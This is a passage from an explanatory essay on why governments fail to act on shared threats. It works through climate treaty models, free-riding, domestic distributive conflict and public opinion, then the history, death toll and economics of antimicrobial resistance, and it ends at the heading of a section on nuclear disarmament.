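A treaty could commit every country to cut emissions if the others do. Because no world government can enforce such a treaty, staying in it must be in each member's interest. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries would remain in a self-enforcing treaty of this kind. We can apply his reasoning to the fifty countries above, assuming that members cut only as long as cutting benefits them as a group.

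| Members | Each member's gain | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | –$2 | $0, because the treaty is not worth having |
| 13 | $2 | $0, because the other twelve would stop cutting |
| 14 | $6 | $52, because the other thirteen would carry on |
| 50 | $150 | $196, because the other 49 would carry on |

Only the treaty with thirteen members is stable. Each member stays because the treaty would collapse if it left, and no outsider wants to join because outsiders already get $52 each without cutting emissions. The thirteen members' cuts produce 26% of the gain that cuts by all fifty would have produced.

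The result is worse when emissions do more damage. If each tonne did $1,000 of damage, a country would save itself $20 by cutting it, and three countries would be enough to make a treaty worthwhile. By the same logic, a fourth would leave, so the treaty would secure only 6% of the possible gain. Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties achieve least when countries have most to gain from cooperating. This is close to the opposite of the mobilization claim that greater danger should bring greater effort. Barrett's finding depends on a simple model in which all countries are alike and have no other dealings with each other.

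Trade is one of those other dealings. Suppose that countries with strict climate policies charge a border tariff of $60 for every tonne of CO2 emitted in making the goods they import. Cutting a tonne would then cost an exporting country $50 but save it $4 in damage and $60 in tariffs, a net gain of $14. Any tariff above $46 would make the cut worthwhile, but only for emissions from goods sold to those countries. If such goods produced a fifth of the exporter's emissions, the tariff would average just $12 per tonne across all its emissions, and the other four fifths would still be cheaper to continue than to cut.

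The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they imported from non-members, whatever its carbon content. Suppose that joining would require a country to cut 100 million tonnes of emissions at a net loss of $46 a tonne, or $4.6 billion a year. If the country exports $200 billion a year to the club and the tariff would cost it 3% of that, or $6 billion, it does better to join. Each new member also enlarges the market in which outsiders face the tariff. In Nordhaus's simulations, no coalition that made more than minimal cuts was stable without penalties, but small tariffs were enough to hold a large one together.

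Nobody has tried a club of this kind. The closest thing is the EU's carbon tariff, which covers a short list of goods such as steel, cement and fertilizer. Developing countries were still fighting it at the conference in Antalya. Tariffs also raise prices for the countries that impose them and invite retaliation, so members would be tempted not to impose them on outsiders.

A large country might change this calculation by going first, if others follow. Houser and colleagues compared the cuts pledged under the Paris Agreement with forecasts of emissions made just before the first pledges. For every tonne that the United States pledged to cut by 2030, other countries pledged 3.9 tonnes in their first pledges. If the American pledge had caused the others, a country bearing 10% of the damage would have gained 4.9 × $20 = $98 from a cut that cost it $50. A country bearing 2% would have gained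 less than $20, so going first would pay only for the largest countries.

The ratio does not show that the American pledge caused the others, since governments would have made some of them anyway. It also depends heavily on what one counts. *Are other countries reciprocating U.S. climate promises?*, from the Washington free-market think tank R Street, looked only at the new promises that followed President Biden's higher target. It found that the American pledge accounted for 71% of the additional cuts promised for 2030, or 0.4 tonnes abroad for each American tonne. Both calculations use promised cuts, and the United States has since abandoned its pledge.

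### Conflict within countries

The free-riding model treats each country as a single actor with one set of interests. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that this leaves out the most important politics, the **distributive conflict** within countries between those who would gain from a climate policy and those who would lose. Coal companies, their workers and the towns around them stand to lose a great deal, while makers of wind turbines and people exposed to floods stand to gain. In this view, whether a government acts depends on which side is stronger, largely regardless of what other countries do.

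The same figures show how such a conflict can block a policy that benefits the country as a whole. With the $60 border tariff, a cut of one million tonnes brings the country $64 million and costs it $50 million. But one coal company may bear the whole $50 million, while the $64 million is spread over ten million citizens at $6.40 each. The company will hire lobbyists, but hardly any citizen will write a letter over $6.40, and each will free-ride on the others' political effort. Olson's theory applies here too, since he wrote largely about groups within countries and why small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large ones. Both explanations therefore involve free-riding, but they differ over whether it does most of its damage between countries or within them.

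Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers. They found little support for the strongest claims about free-riding in many important cases, and concluded that governments had adopted climate policies regardless of whether others did so or a treaty restrained free-riders. For example, Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before the climate convention existed. Australia began charging for carbon in 2012 under a Labor government and stopped in 2014 under a conservative one, though its trading partners had not changed their policies in between. The US Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 and repealed many of them in 2025, after a change of government.

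Interests that profit from carbon can capture policy in autocracies as well as democracies, sometimes to a similar degree, according to Hafner-Burton and Mildenberger in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*.

The two explanations can also fit together. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, starts from the fact that the costs of action fall first on fossil fuel producers. These producers either pass the costs on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. When the lobbying succeeds in enough countries, nearly everyone does too little, as the free-riding model predicts.

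### Telling the explanations apart

Both explanations predict too little action, so rising emissions are not evidence for one over the other. Aklin and Mildenberger tested for free-riding by checking whether governments matched each other's policies and did nothing without a treaty, as they would be expected to if they feared free-riders. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that standard models imply neither behavior, and that the tests were therefore uninformative.

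The worked example supports them. Each country was $46 better off not cutting, whatever the others did, so it had no reason to match their cuts. It might even cut less when others cut, because each remaining tonne does less harm in a cooler world. A country that could make some cuts for less than $4 would make them without a treaty, so early carbon taxes do not refute the model. Aklin and Mildenberger responded in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023) that evidence for free-riding is still lacking. Their complaint is reasonable, because a model compatible with both action and inaction needs to predict something else before anyone can test it.

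It does predict how governments respond when others promise more. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) used this prediction to compare the two explanations with a third, conditional cooperation, in which governments are willing to do more if others do too.

| | Free-riding | Conditional cooperation | Distributive conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries strengthen their targets | Same target or a weaker one | Stronger target | Same target |
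| A different party takes power at home | Little change | Little change | Large change |
| Trading partners impose a carbon tariff | Larger cuts | Larger cuts if others join in | Depends on how powerful exporters are |

Rowan tested the first row, and the other two rows follow from the reasoning above. He studied the 112 countries whose targets could be expressed as numbers in both 2015 and 2021. Seventy-three had strengthened their targets, nine had kept them and thirty had weakened them. He then tested whether a country's 2021 target depended on its closest partners' 2015 targets, allowing for its own 2015 target. He measured closeness in two ways, by trade and by shared membership of international organizations.

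When a country's trading partners had set targets one percentage point stronger on average, the country's own new target was also about one point stronger. Free-riding would produce the opposite pattern. When Rowan included both trade and political ties, the effect of trade faded but that of political ties mostly remained. He concluded that governments were cooperating conditionally, and that the Paris Agreement had encouraged them to.

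In *The Power of Peers*, Van Coppenolle (2025) ran a similar test and got a more mixed result. Countries' ambitions moved closer to those of countries that were in the same region, had similar levels of democracy or were on the same geopolitical side, but ambitions diverged between groups of countries at different levels of development.

These results count against the simplest forms of both explanations, but less than they appear to. A government can match its neighbour's pledge while planning to leave the work to others. Neighbours also share influences unrelated to reciprocity, such as falling solar panel prices or the same wave of climate protests. The political scientist Justin Melnick adds that governments learn from each other. When one country adopts a climate policy, others take it as a sign that a green economy is workable and popular, and some then follow in their own interest.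 But the policy also tempts them to free-ride. If learning is the stronger effect, countries will appear to move together even though free-riding is holding all of them back.

*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries on how people react to foreign climate pledges. The pledges raised support for more ambition at home only when they were unconditional, not when they depended on other countries acting. Yet more than 120 countries have attached conditions to their Paris pledges, asking for finance or for more effort from others. Governments therefore bargain as if reciprocity mattered, although the voters they answer to seem unmoved by conditional pledges.

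Statements by politicians are harder to interpret. Before Kyoto, US senators gave free-riding as their reason for rejecting any treaty that exempted developing countries. According to a study that Rowan cites, Canada's negotiators at Kyoto had instructions to set their target relative to Washington's. In both cases, governments seem to be reacting to each other. But a senator from a coal state who opposes any climate policy can also cite China, because that sounds better than defending coal companies. When China made a pledge alongside the United States in 2014, Republican leaders in the Senate still objected that China had promised too little, so it remains unclear whether they were worried about free-riding or opposed climate policy anyway.

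US agencies use an official estimate of the damage from a tonne of CO2 when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Under President Obama, it covered damage worldwide. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, and the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that this had made the estimate about seven times lower. In the example's terms, officials had replaced the $200 with the country's own share, as the free-riding model describes. President Biden restored the global figure in 2021, so whether officials used the free-riding calculation depended on which party won the election. A party that ignores foreign damage will do too little even if no coal company lobbies it. Counting foreign damage doesn't remove domestic opposition, because the party still has to win elections against voters and industries that would rather not pay for cuts.

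### Concern without action

The largest survey on whether people care enough to act on climate change suggests that they do. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre et al., 2024) reports how nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries answered four questions in the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022.

| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would give 1% of household income every month to fight global warming | 69% |
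| Think people in their country should try to fight it | 86% |
| Think their government should do more | 89% |
| Average guess at how many compatriots would give 1% | 43% |

Respondents underestimated the share of their compatriots willing to contribute by 26 percentage points, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people hold a view and wrongly believe that others don't. This matters because people are more willing to contribute when they expect others to. Each extra percentage point of compatriots whom respondents thought willing was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance of being willing themselves. If the belief causes the willingness, correcting the whole error would add about 12 points to the 69% who are willing. But willingness may also cause the belief, since people who would give tend to assume that others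 would.

The survey therefore suggests an obstacle besides cost. Someone willing to pay a share may hold back if they expect to pay alone, and a politician who misjudges voters may drop a policy that most of them want. People in the countries best able to pay were also less willing to do so. In the richest fifth of countries, 62% would give 1% of their income, compared with 78% in the poorest fifth.

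The survey does not show that 69% of the world would really give 1% of their income, because saying yes in an interview does not commit anyone to pay. The question mentioned no tax, price rise or limit on driving, and respondents may have given the answer that sounded decent. For telephone interviews, the median response rate across countries was only 9%, and people who agree to an interview may be more public-spirited than those who hang up. Still, the answer does distinguish more generous people from less generous ones. In an American sample of about 2,000 people who could divide up to $450 of real money between themselves and a climate charity, those who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more than those who said they would not.

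Votes on actual policies have been less encouraging. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and air tickets. Two years later 59% approved a law that set a net-zero target, subsidized the replacement of oil and gas heating, and imposed no new taxes. Many voters must have wanted climate action both times. The law that passed put the cost in the general budget, where it was less visible, which is largely what the distributive account would lead us to expect.

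Most people already believe that climate change is happening. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which 73% of Americans and 86% of people worldwide hold this belief, though many do not act on it. They think that getting these believers to act may achieve more than convincing the minority who deny the problem.

### Doubt and delay

Public belief might have come sooner if fossil fuel companies had not worked against it. The historians of science Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes examined 187 documents that ExxonMobil and its predecessors produced between 1977 and 2014. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers by company scientists acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the company's advertorials, which are paid advertisements written like opinion columns, acknowledged this, and 81%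 expressed doubt. The advertorials appeared in the *New York Times*, where many more people could read them than would read a technical paper.

ExxonMobil objected that the study had mixed statements from Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Supran and Oreskes defended their work in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), and in a further analysis they found misleading advertising by each company. Their work documents what the companies knew and what they told the public, but a study of documents cannot measure how many votes or laws the advertisements changed. Still, a company pays to spread doubt because it expects a well-informed public to be bad for business, so these companies seem to have taken the mobilization claim seriously. The advertising also makes it harder to separate knowledge from interests as explanations,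 because one side in the distributive conflict was paying to keep the other side uncertain.

The costs of cutting emissions come at once and most of the benefits come decades later, which works against climate policy even among people who are certain about climate change. Economists use a discount rate to convert future benefits into present ones. At 3% a year, $200 of damage avoided fifty years from now is worth about $46 today, so a cut that costs $50 costs more than it saves, even for the world as a whole. At 5%, the same $200 is worth about $17. The worked example avoided this problem by treating the $200 as already discounted to the present.

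Elected politicians have reason to discount the future even more steeply. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US federal spending on natural disasters with county election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A president who wants votes therefore has more reason to fund relief than preparation. The neglect of prevention is probably worse for climate change, which is far less familiar to voters than storms that return every few years, and which will harm people not yet born.

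### How well decision-makers understood the stakes

By 1992 ministers had been told that the planet would warm and roughly how much. They knew much less about what the warming would cost. Nordhaus published an influential economic model that year in which the best policy was to cut emissions by only about 10–15% below their uncontrolled path. In 2010 US officials put the damage from a tonne of CO2 at about $21. By 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate was about $190, partly because the agency gave more weight to the future and partly because research had found more damage. An official who trusted the $21 figure would have rejected a cut costing $50 a tonne as a waste of money, even if every other country had agreed to make cuts too.

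Some policymakers did not accept the science, or would not say publicly that they did. In January 2015 the US Senate voted 98–1 that climate change is real and not a hoax. On the same day, only 50 of the 100 senators voted for a statement that human activity contributes to it significantly, which scientific advisers had been telling presidents for half a century. The second vote may reflect party loyalty more than senators' private beliefs, but a legislature that will not acknowledge the human contribution is unlikely to pass laws to reduce it.

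A defender of the mobilization claim could fairly argue that 2006 is a better starting date than 1992, because leaders in 1992 knew of the danger but not its full cost. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned and published in 2006, estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, and that preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. Nordhaus and other economists objected to its low discount rate, so it did not settle how fast to act. But governments then had an official estimate that acting was several times cheaper than not acting, and in the twenty years since, they have not brought global emissions down.

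## Antimicrobial resistance

In 1947, more than forty years before governments began to negotiate over the climate, the British government restricted the sale of penicillin because it feared bacteria would become resistant. Resistant bacteria now contribute to nearly five million deaths a year. Some countries have sharply reduced antibiotic use on farms, and far fewer young children die of resistant infections than in 1990. But most governments have not funded their plans against antimicrobial resistance (AMR), and drug companies have little reason to develop replacements for failing antibiotics. Viruses, fungi and parasites also become resistant to drugs, though most research and policy concerns bacteria.

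### How resistance spreads

When a bacterium divides, it sometimes miscopies its genes, and a few of these errors make it harder to kill. For example, an error might lead it to produce an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic.

Suppose an infection contains 100 million bacteria, ten of which are resistant to a drug. The drug kills all the others, and the patient's immune system can usually deal with the ten survivors. If it does not, and they double every hour, they will have more than 100 million descendants within a day, all resistant. The patient can then infect other people, and the same drug will not help them.

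Bacteria also pass resistance genes directly to one another, even across species. An antibiotic acts on harmless gut bacteria as well as those causing the illness, so it can favour resistance genes that dangerous bacteria later pick up. Resistance to one drug may protect against a related one. Farmers used to give poultry an antibiotic called avoparcin, and bacteria in the birds became resistant to vancomycin, an important human medicine, according to *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock*.

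Antibiotic effectiveness is a commons, so a use that helps one patient or herd can do more harm to everyone else than good. Suppose that a course of pills for a mild infection is worth $10 to the patient and adds $15 to the future cost of treating other people. The patient bears almost none of that cost, so they take the pills. A million such patients would gain $10 million and add $15 million to the cost of treating others. But the same pills may save the life of someone with pneumonia, so the aim is to avoid only the uses that do more harm than good. Vaccines and clean water avoid this trade-off by preventing infections, so fewer people need antibiotics.

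### Warnings since 1945

In his 1945 Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Alexander Fleming explained that microbes easily became resistant in the laboratory when he exposed them to doses too weak to kill them. The same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr. X who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little and infects his wife with the surviving bacteria. She gets pneumonia, the penicillin fails and she dies. Fleming blamed the husband and advised anyone who used penicillin to use enough. He was right about the mechanism, but taking enough doesn't fully prevent resistance, because any use of an antibiotic can favour resistant bacteria.

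*Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018), a history of antibiotics on British farms, describes how quickly the government acted on this fear and then set it aside. The Penicillin Act of 1947 made the drug available only on prescription. In 1953, however, Parliament let farmers mix penicillin and a second antibiotic into animal feed without a prescription, because small regular doses, the kind Fleming had warned about, make animals grow faster on less food. Health officials objected that the change would defeat the purpose of the 1947 act, and one member of Parliament asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". Other experts said the risk was negligible, and one argued that doctors could turn to different antibiotics if penicillin failed. The government wanted more meat and fewer feed imports, and its officials were often keener on antibiotic feed than farmers were.

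By around 1960, government bacteriologists were warning that resistant strains from farms could harm people. An official committee under the biologist Michael Swann agreed in 1969, and proposed letting farmers buy an antibiotic for feed without a prescription only if it had little or no use as a medicine. Britain stopped the use of penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters in the early 1970s. The European Community also restricted them in a 1970 directive, which is listed in *Policies and strategies to control antimicrobial resistance in livestock production*.

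These rules still let vets prescribe the same drugs for routine disease prevention, often at the doses farmers had previously used to promote growth. *A History of Antibiotic Abuse*, by the Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics, reports that their use in feed kept rising. The alliance campaigns against farm use, but Kirchhelle also concluded that the Swann report had failed to reduce either total consumption or resistance. Some antibiotics that the committee had considered safe for feed also turned out to favour resistance to medical ones. The report did not achieve its purpose, even though a minister told Parliament in 1986 that the government had followed most of the committee's recommendations, according to Hansard. She also said that the expert group on antimicrobials had closed in 1980 for lack of resources.

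*Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks* states that nearly two decades passed between the Swann report and concrete government action. That overlooks the bans of the early 1970s, but it fairly describes how long it took for any country to stop all use of antimicrobials as growth promoters.

In 2001 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a global strategy that urged governments to require prescriptions for antibiotics used against disease in farm animals and to phase out growth promoters that were also human medicines. Few countries put much of it into practice. In 2015 WHO's members adopted a global action plan and agreed to write national plans within two years.

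### How many people die

The most thorough estimates of the harm come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, drew on 520 million patient records and bacterial samples, and used models to fill the gaps for countries with little or no data. They counted deaths in two ways:

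- *Associated* deaths are those that would not have happened if the person had never caught the resistant infection.
- *Attributable* deaths are those that would not have happened if the person had caught the same infection but ordinary drugs had worked against it.

In 2021, 4.71 million deaths were associated with antimicrobial resistance, and 1.14 million of those were attributable to it. Adding the two figures would count the attributable deaths twice. Of every 100 people who died with a resistant infection, about 24 would have lived if the bacteria had been susceptible to the drugs.

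| | 1990 | 2019 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated deaths (millions) | 4.78 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 8.22 |
| Attributable deaths (millions) | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.91 |
| Attributable deaths per 100,000 people | 19.8 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 20.4 |

The dip after 2019 may not last. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people caught fewer bacterial infections, and the virus killed some frail patients who might otherwise have died of one.

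The total stayed nearly constant between 1990 and 2019 because large changes in opposite directions mostly offset each other. Naghavi and colleagues estimated how much each factor alone would have changed the yearly number of associated deaths. Sepsis, which appears in the list, is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs.

| Factor | Change in yearly associated deaths, 1990–2019 |
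|---|---|
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Ageing | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis | –3,090,000 |
| Different types of infection | –181,000 |
| Different bacteria causing them | +227,000 |
| More resistance in those bacteria | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

Young children gained most from the lower death rate. Among those under five, deaths attributable to resistance fell from 488,000 in 1990 to 193,000 in 2021, largely because of vaccines, clean water and sanitation. Fewer children now develop sepsis, but those who do are somewhat more likely than before to have a resistant infection, which is harder to treat. Among people aged 70 and over, attributable deaths rose by almost 90%. There are now more people in this age group, they more often have other illnesses, and vaccines protect them less well.

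The GRAM project forecasts 39.1 million deaths attributable to resistance from 2025 to 2050, with an uncertainty range of 33 to 46 million. The researchers divided causes of death into 19 groups and calculated the share of each group's past deaths that was due to resistance. They projected those shares forward using the average of 12 statistical models, then multiplied them by separate forecasts of total deaths from each cause. For example, if resistance were projected to cause 6% of a group's deaths in 2050, and 10 million people were expected to die of those causes that year, the group would add 600,000 deaths to the forecast.

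This method extends past trends, so it leaves out new resistant strains that might emerge suddenly. The past trends are also uncertain, because few countries monitored resistance before 2000. The attributable death rate for the whole population is forecast to rise from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022 to 20.4 in 2050, but adjusting for age lowers the 2050 figure to 12.4. Most of the forecast increase in deaths therefore comes from a larger and older population, and relatively little from drugs losing their effectiveness. News reports often quote 39 million deaths by 2050 beside nearly five million a year today, but the first figure counts attributable deaths and the second counts associated deaths. The forecast for associated deaths by 2050 is 169 million.

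One in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a notice from WHO's regional office for the Americas. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for over 40% of the antibiotics that WHO monitored, typically by 5–15% a year. The figures come from more than 100 countries and cover common infections, such as those of the urinary tract and blood. They may overstate resistance in places where doctors order a laboratory test only after a first drug has failed.

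### Why new antibiotics earn too little

New antibiotics could in principle replace the failing ones, but they are a poor investment. Doctors should reserve a new antibiotic for infections that nothing else can treat, so that bacteria have few chances to become resistant to it, but this restraint reduces the manufacturer's sales.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a drug and charges $500 for a course. If a million patients a year take it, the company earns $500 million a year and recovers the $1 billion in two years. If doctors reserve it for 10,000 patients a year, the company earns $5 million a year and would need 200 years. It could charge far more, but then poor countries couldn't afford the drug. Or it could persuade doctors to prescribe the drug more often, but then resistance would develop faster.

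The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018, sold less than $1 million worth of it that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Most large drug companies had already left the field. WHO counted 90 antibacterial agents in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, and judged only 15 of them innovative. In 2024, Yvan Hutin, a WHO director, called the pipeline "dry" and noted that resistance often appears within ten years of a new drug (Cullinan, 2024, *UN Draft AMR Declaration Drops Targets for Cutting Animal Antibiotic Use*). Most drugs in late-stage development are variations on existing types, so some bacteria are already partly resistant to them.

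One solution is to pay for access to the drug rather than for each dose. If health services together paid $150 million a year for ten years, however much they used, the company in the example would recover its $1 billion and have no reason to oversell the drug. England began such a scheme in 2022, paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, and has since opened it to more drugs. Sweden guarantees manufacturers a minimum income for keeping certain antibiotics available.

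These schemes show that a health service can pay for antibiotics without tying the payment to sales. They are still too small to revive the industry, since £10 million a year would repay only a fraction of the cost of a new drug. The English fee covers roughly England's share of what a developer needs, so the approach works only if other rich countries pay their shares too. Each country is tempted to free-ride, because a new antibiotic will be available to all of them once enough others have paid.

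### Plans without budgets

More than 170 countries have written a national plan on resistance, so the 2015 global plan has succeeded in getting plans written, but far fewer countries fund them. In a 2023 survey cited by Naghavi and colleagues, only 11.3% of the countries that responded were funding their plans. For 2024, about 10% of countries reported dedicated domestic money, and 29% had worked out what their plan would cost and budgeted for it, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*.

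In September 2024 all 193 members of the United Nations adopted a political declaration on resistance, as CIDRAP's *UN calls for action, accountability on antimicrobial resistance* reported from the meeting. An earlier UN meeting, in 2016, had aimed mainly to raise awareness, whereas this one set targets for 2030. WOAH's *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* (2024), a joint release from the World Organisation for Animal Health and three UN agencies, lists the main ones:

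- 10% fewer deaths associated with bacterial resistance than the 4.95 million estimated for 2019;
- funded national plans in at least 60% of countries, with the help of $100 million in international money;
- at least 70% of the antibiotics used in human medicine to come from a WHO list of drugs less likely to cause resistance.

The $100 million comes to about $500,000 per member state. It is meant to attract further spending, but governments would still have to cover nearly all the cost themselves.

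A draft from May 2024 had also called for a cut of at least 30% in antimicrobial use in farming and food production. By September the negotiators had replaced this with a promise to reduce use "meaningfully", which left agriculture without a measurable goal, although it uses more antibiotics than medicine does. Cullinan reported that the change followed pressure from the veterinary drug industry and from meat-exporting countries, including the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Her source for the countries' role was an American campaign group, so that role is less certain than the change itself, which is plain from the drafts. An official at WOAH said only that there were "a lot of sensitivities" around farm animals, and another said that countries would set their own targets.

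The target for deaths will also be hard to meet. In the GRAM forecast, attributable deaths rise by 13.4% between 2022 and 2030 if nothing further is done. Associated deaths in 2021 were already about 5% below the 2019 figure, but that was during the pandemic.

Rich countries have meanwhile cut the aid that pays for monitoring. In 2025 the British government decided to stop supporting the Fleming Fund, which had equipped laboratories and trained their staff in Africa and Asia, and helped pay for the GRAM study. Total development aid fell by about 23% that year, a Nigerian delegate told WHO's governing body in 2026. WHO's 2025 surveillance report was the first to estimate how common resistance to 22 key antibiotics was, according to the Fleming Fund's *WHO launches the Global Antibiotic Resistance Surveillance (GLASS) Report 2025*. Without working laboratories, countries can't tell whether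 they are meeting their targets or which drugs still work in their hospitals.

### Countries that cut farm use

In 1986, Sweden became the first country to ban all antibiotic growth promoters. Nearly all Swedish pig and broiler feed contained them at the time. But consumers disliked the practice, and the farmers' own federation adopted a policy of restraint in 1981 and asked for a complete ban in 1984, as *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals* recounts. When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, it had to produce scientific evidence to keep the ban.

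Danish farmers stopped using antibiotic growth promoters in the 1990s, after research linked one of them, avoparcin, to vancomycin resistance. A 2002 WHO review found only a small effect on pig production and no harm to poultry, according to *Nonmedical Uses of Antibiotics*. The drug industry had predicted economic losses and worse animal welfare. The EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters in 2006, so that farmers in one member state could not undercut those in another by continuing to use them.

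Banning one use of antibiotics does not guarantee that farmers will use less overall, as Britain found after the Swann report. Danish vets prescribed more antibiotics for sick pigs after the ban, until the government began to penalize heavy users in 2010. The largest falls came when governments and farmers set targets for total use. The Dutch government called for a 50% cut between 2009 and 2013, and an independent institute compared each farm with others of its type. Farmers met the target, and within about a decade they had cut their use by roughly 70%. In Britain, sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals fell by 59% between 2014 and 2022, mostly under voluntary targets that each branch of farming helped set. Since 2022, the EU has prohibited the routine use of antibiotics to prevent disease in healthy animals.

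Using fewer antibiotics appears to reduce resistance. Tang and colleagues pooled dozens of studies in 2017 and found that restrictions on farm antibiotics lowered the share of resistant bacteria in the animals by about 15 percentage points. There was less evidence on people, and most of it came from those who worked with animals, so the benefit to hospital patients is harder to establish.

Governments succeeded here without a global treaty, for reasons that don't apply equally elsewhere. The growth promoters turned out to be worth little to farmers with clean, well-run barns. These countries had good veterinary services, and their own farmers and patients probably received much of the benefit. In about a fifth of the countries that report to WOAH, farmers still use antibiotics to promote growth.

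### Too much in some places, too little in others

A simple worldwide limit on antibiotics would be unjust because many people still can't get the ones they need. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership estimated that in eight low- and middle-income countries, including India, Kenya and Brazil, only 6.9% of people with certain highly resistant infections received a suitable drug in 2019. The people who would lose most from a limit also already suffer most from resistance. Sub-Saharan Africa had 18.5 deaths attributable to resistance per 100,000 people in 2021, compared with 11.4 in high-income countries, according to Naghavi and colleagues.

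In human medicine, the 2024 declaration sets a target for which antibiotics people use rather than how many. If every country instead had to cut its antibiotic use by 30%, a country where doctors prescribe half of all courses for colds could comply without harming anyone, but one where children with pneumonia often go untreated would have to turn more of them away. A poor country can meet the declaration's target while treating more patients, provided that most of the added drugs are on WHO's preferred list.

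Shortage and misuse also occur together. Zambia's delegation said in 2026 that more than half of the country's prescriptions are for drugs that WHO wants doctors to use sparingly. WHO estimates that one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or fake. A patient whose pills contain too little active ingredient is underdosed, like Fleming's Mr. X, even if they follow the doctor's instructions exactly.

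Naghavi and colleagues compared two ways of reducing deaths between 2025 and 2050. In one, companies steadily develop new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, whose outer membrane keeps out many antibiotics, and this prevents 11.1 million deaths from resistance. In the other, every country brings its treatment of infections up to the standard of the best-performing 15%, and this prevents 92 million deaths. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second includes deaths unrelated to resistance, but they still suggest that wider access to existing drugs could save more lives than developing new ones.

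Access was also the main dispute over the latest global plan, which runs from 2026 to 2036. WHO's executive board postponed the plan in February 2026, after Brazil, Colombia and Indonesia objected to draft wording that companies would share patents and manufacturing knowledge on "voluntary and mutually agreed" terms. The three countries feared that this would weaken their right under trade law to override a patent in a health emergency. The compromise calls for sharing technology in line with international and national rules. Britain and Germany accepted it but said they would still interpret the sharing as voluntary.

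The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the plan on 23 May 2026, according to WHO's *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026). Health Policy Watch reported that the plan gives priority to preventing infections, whereas the 2015 plan relied more on new drugs. The plan isn't legally binding, and it offers little to countries at war, where damaged hospitals and water systems help resistance spread. WHO's director-general will report on progress in 2027, 2029 and 2031.

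### The four questions

Bacteriologists knew about resistance by 1945, and British ministers legislated against it two years later. From 2001, every WHO member had a strategy to follow. But nobody knew with much confidence how many people resistance was killing worldwide until the first GRAM estimate appeared in 2022. Governments therefore understood the mechanism long before they knew the scale of the harm, and 2001 is a fairer starting point than 1945 for judging the world's response.

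*Was there a workable remedy?* There was one for unnecessary use, and the Danish experience suggests that part of it cost farmers very little. Vaccination, clean water and hospital hygiene also work, and most countries could afford more of them. WHO estimates that prevention and better prescribing could avert 110 million deaths associated with resistance by 2050 and bring nearly $1 trillion in economic gains. Developing new antibiotics is harder, both scientifically and commercially, and bacteria will eventually become resistant to those too.

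The Dutch halved antibiotic use on farms in about four years, so a quarter of a century was enough time to cut unnecessary use. It was barely enough to bring new drugs to patients, because development often takes more than ten years and the payment schemes that might encourage it are recent.

*How does the result compare with the stated goal, and with the counterfactual?* Most governments wrote the national plans they had agreed to, but only about one in ten has funded its plan, against a target of six in ten by 2030. They are also likely to miss the target for deaths. They set no global target for farm use, so nobody can say whether they have failed there. If sepsis had remained as deadly as in 1990, deaths associated with resistance would have been about three million higher in 2019. But most of that improvement came from vaccines, sanitation and better hospitals, which governments would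 have wanted even if every antibiotic still worked. Growing resistance added 675,000 deaths a year over the same period. Nobody knows how many more it would have added without the farm bans and more careful prescribing.

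## Nuclear disarmament

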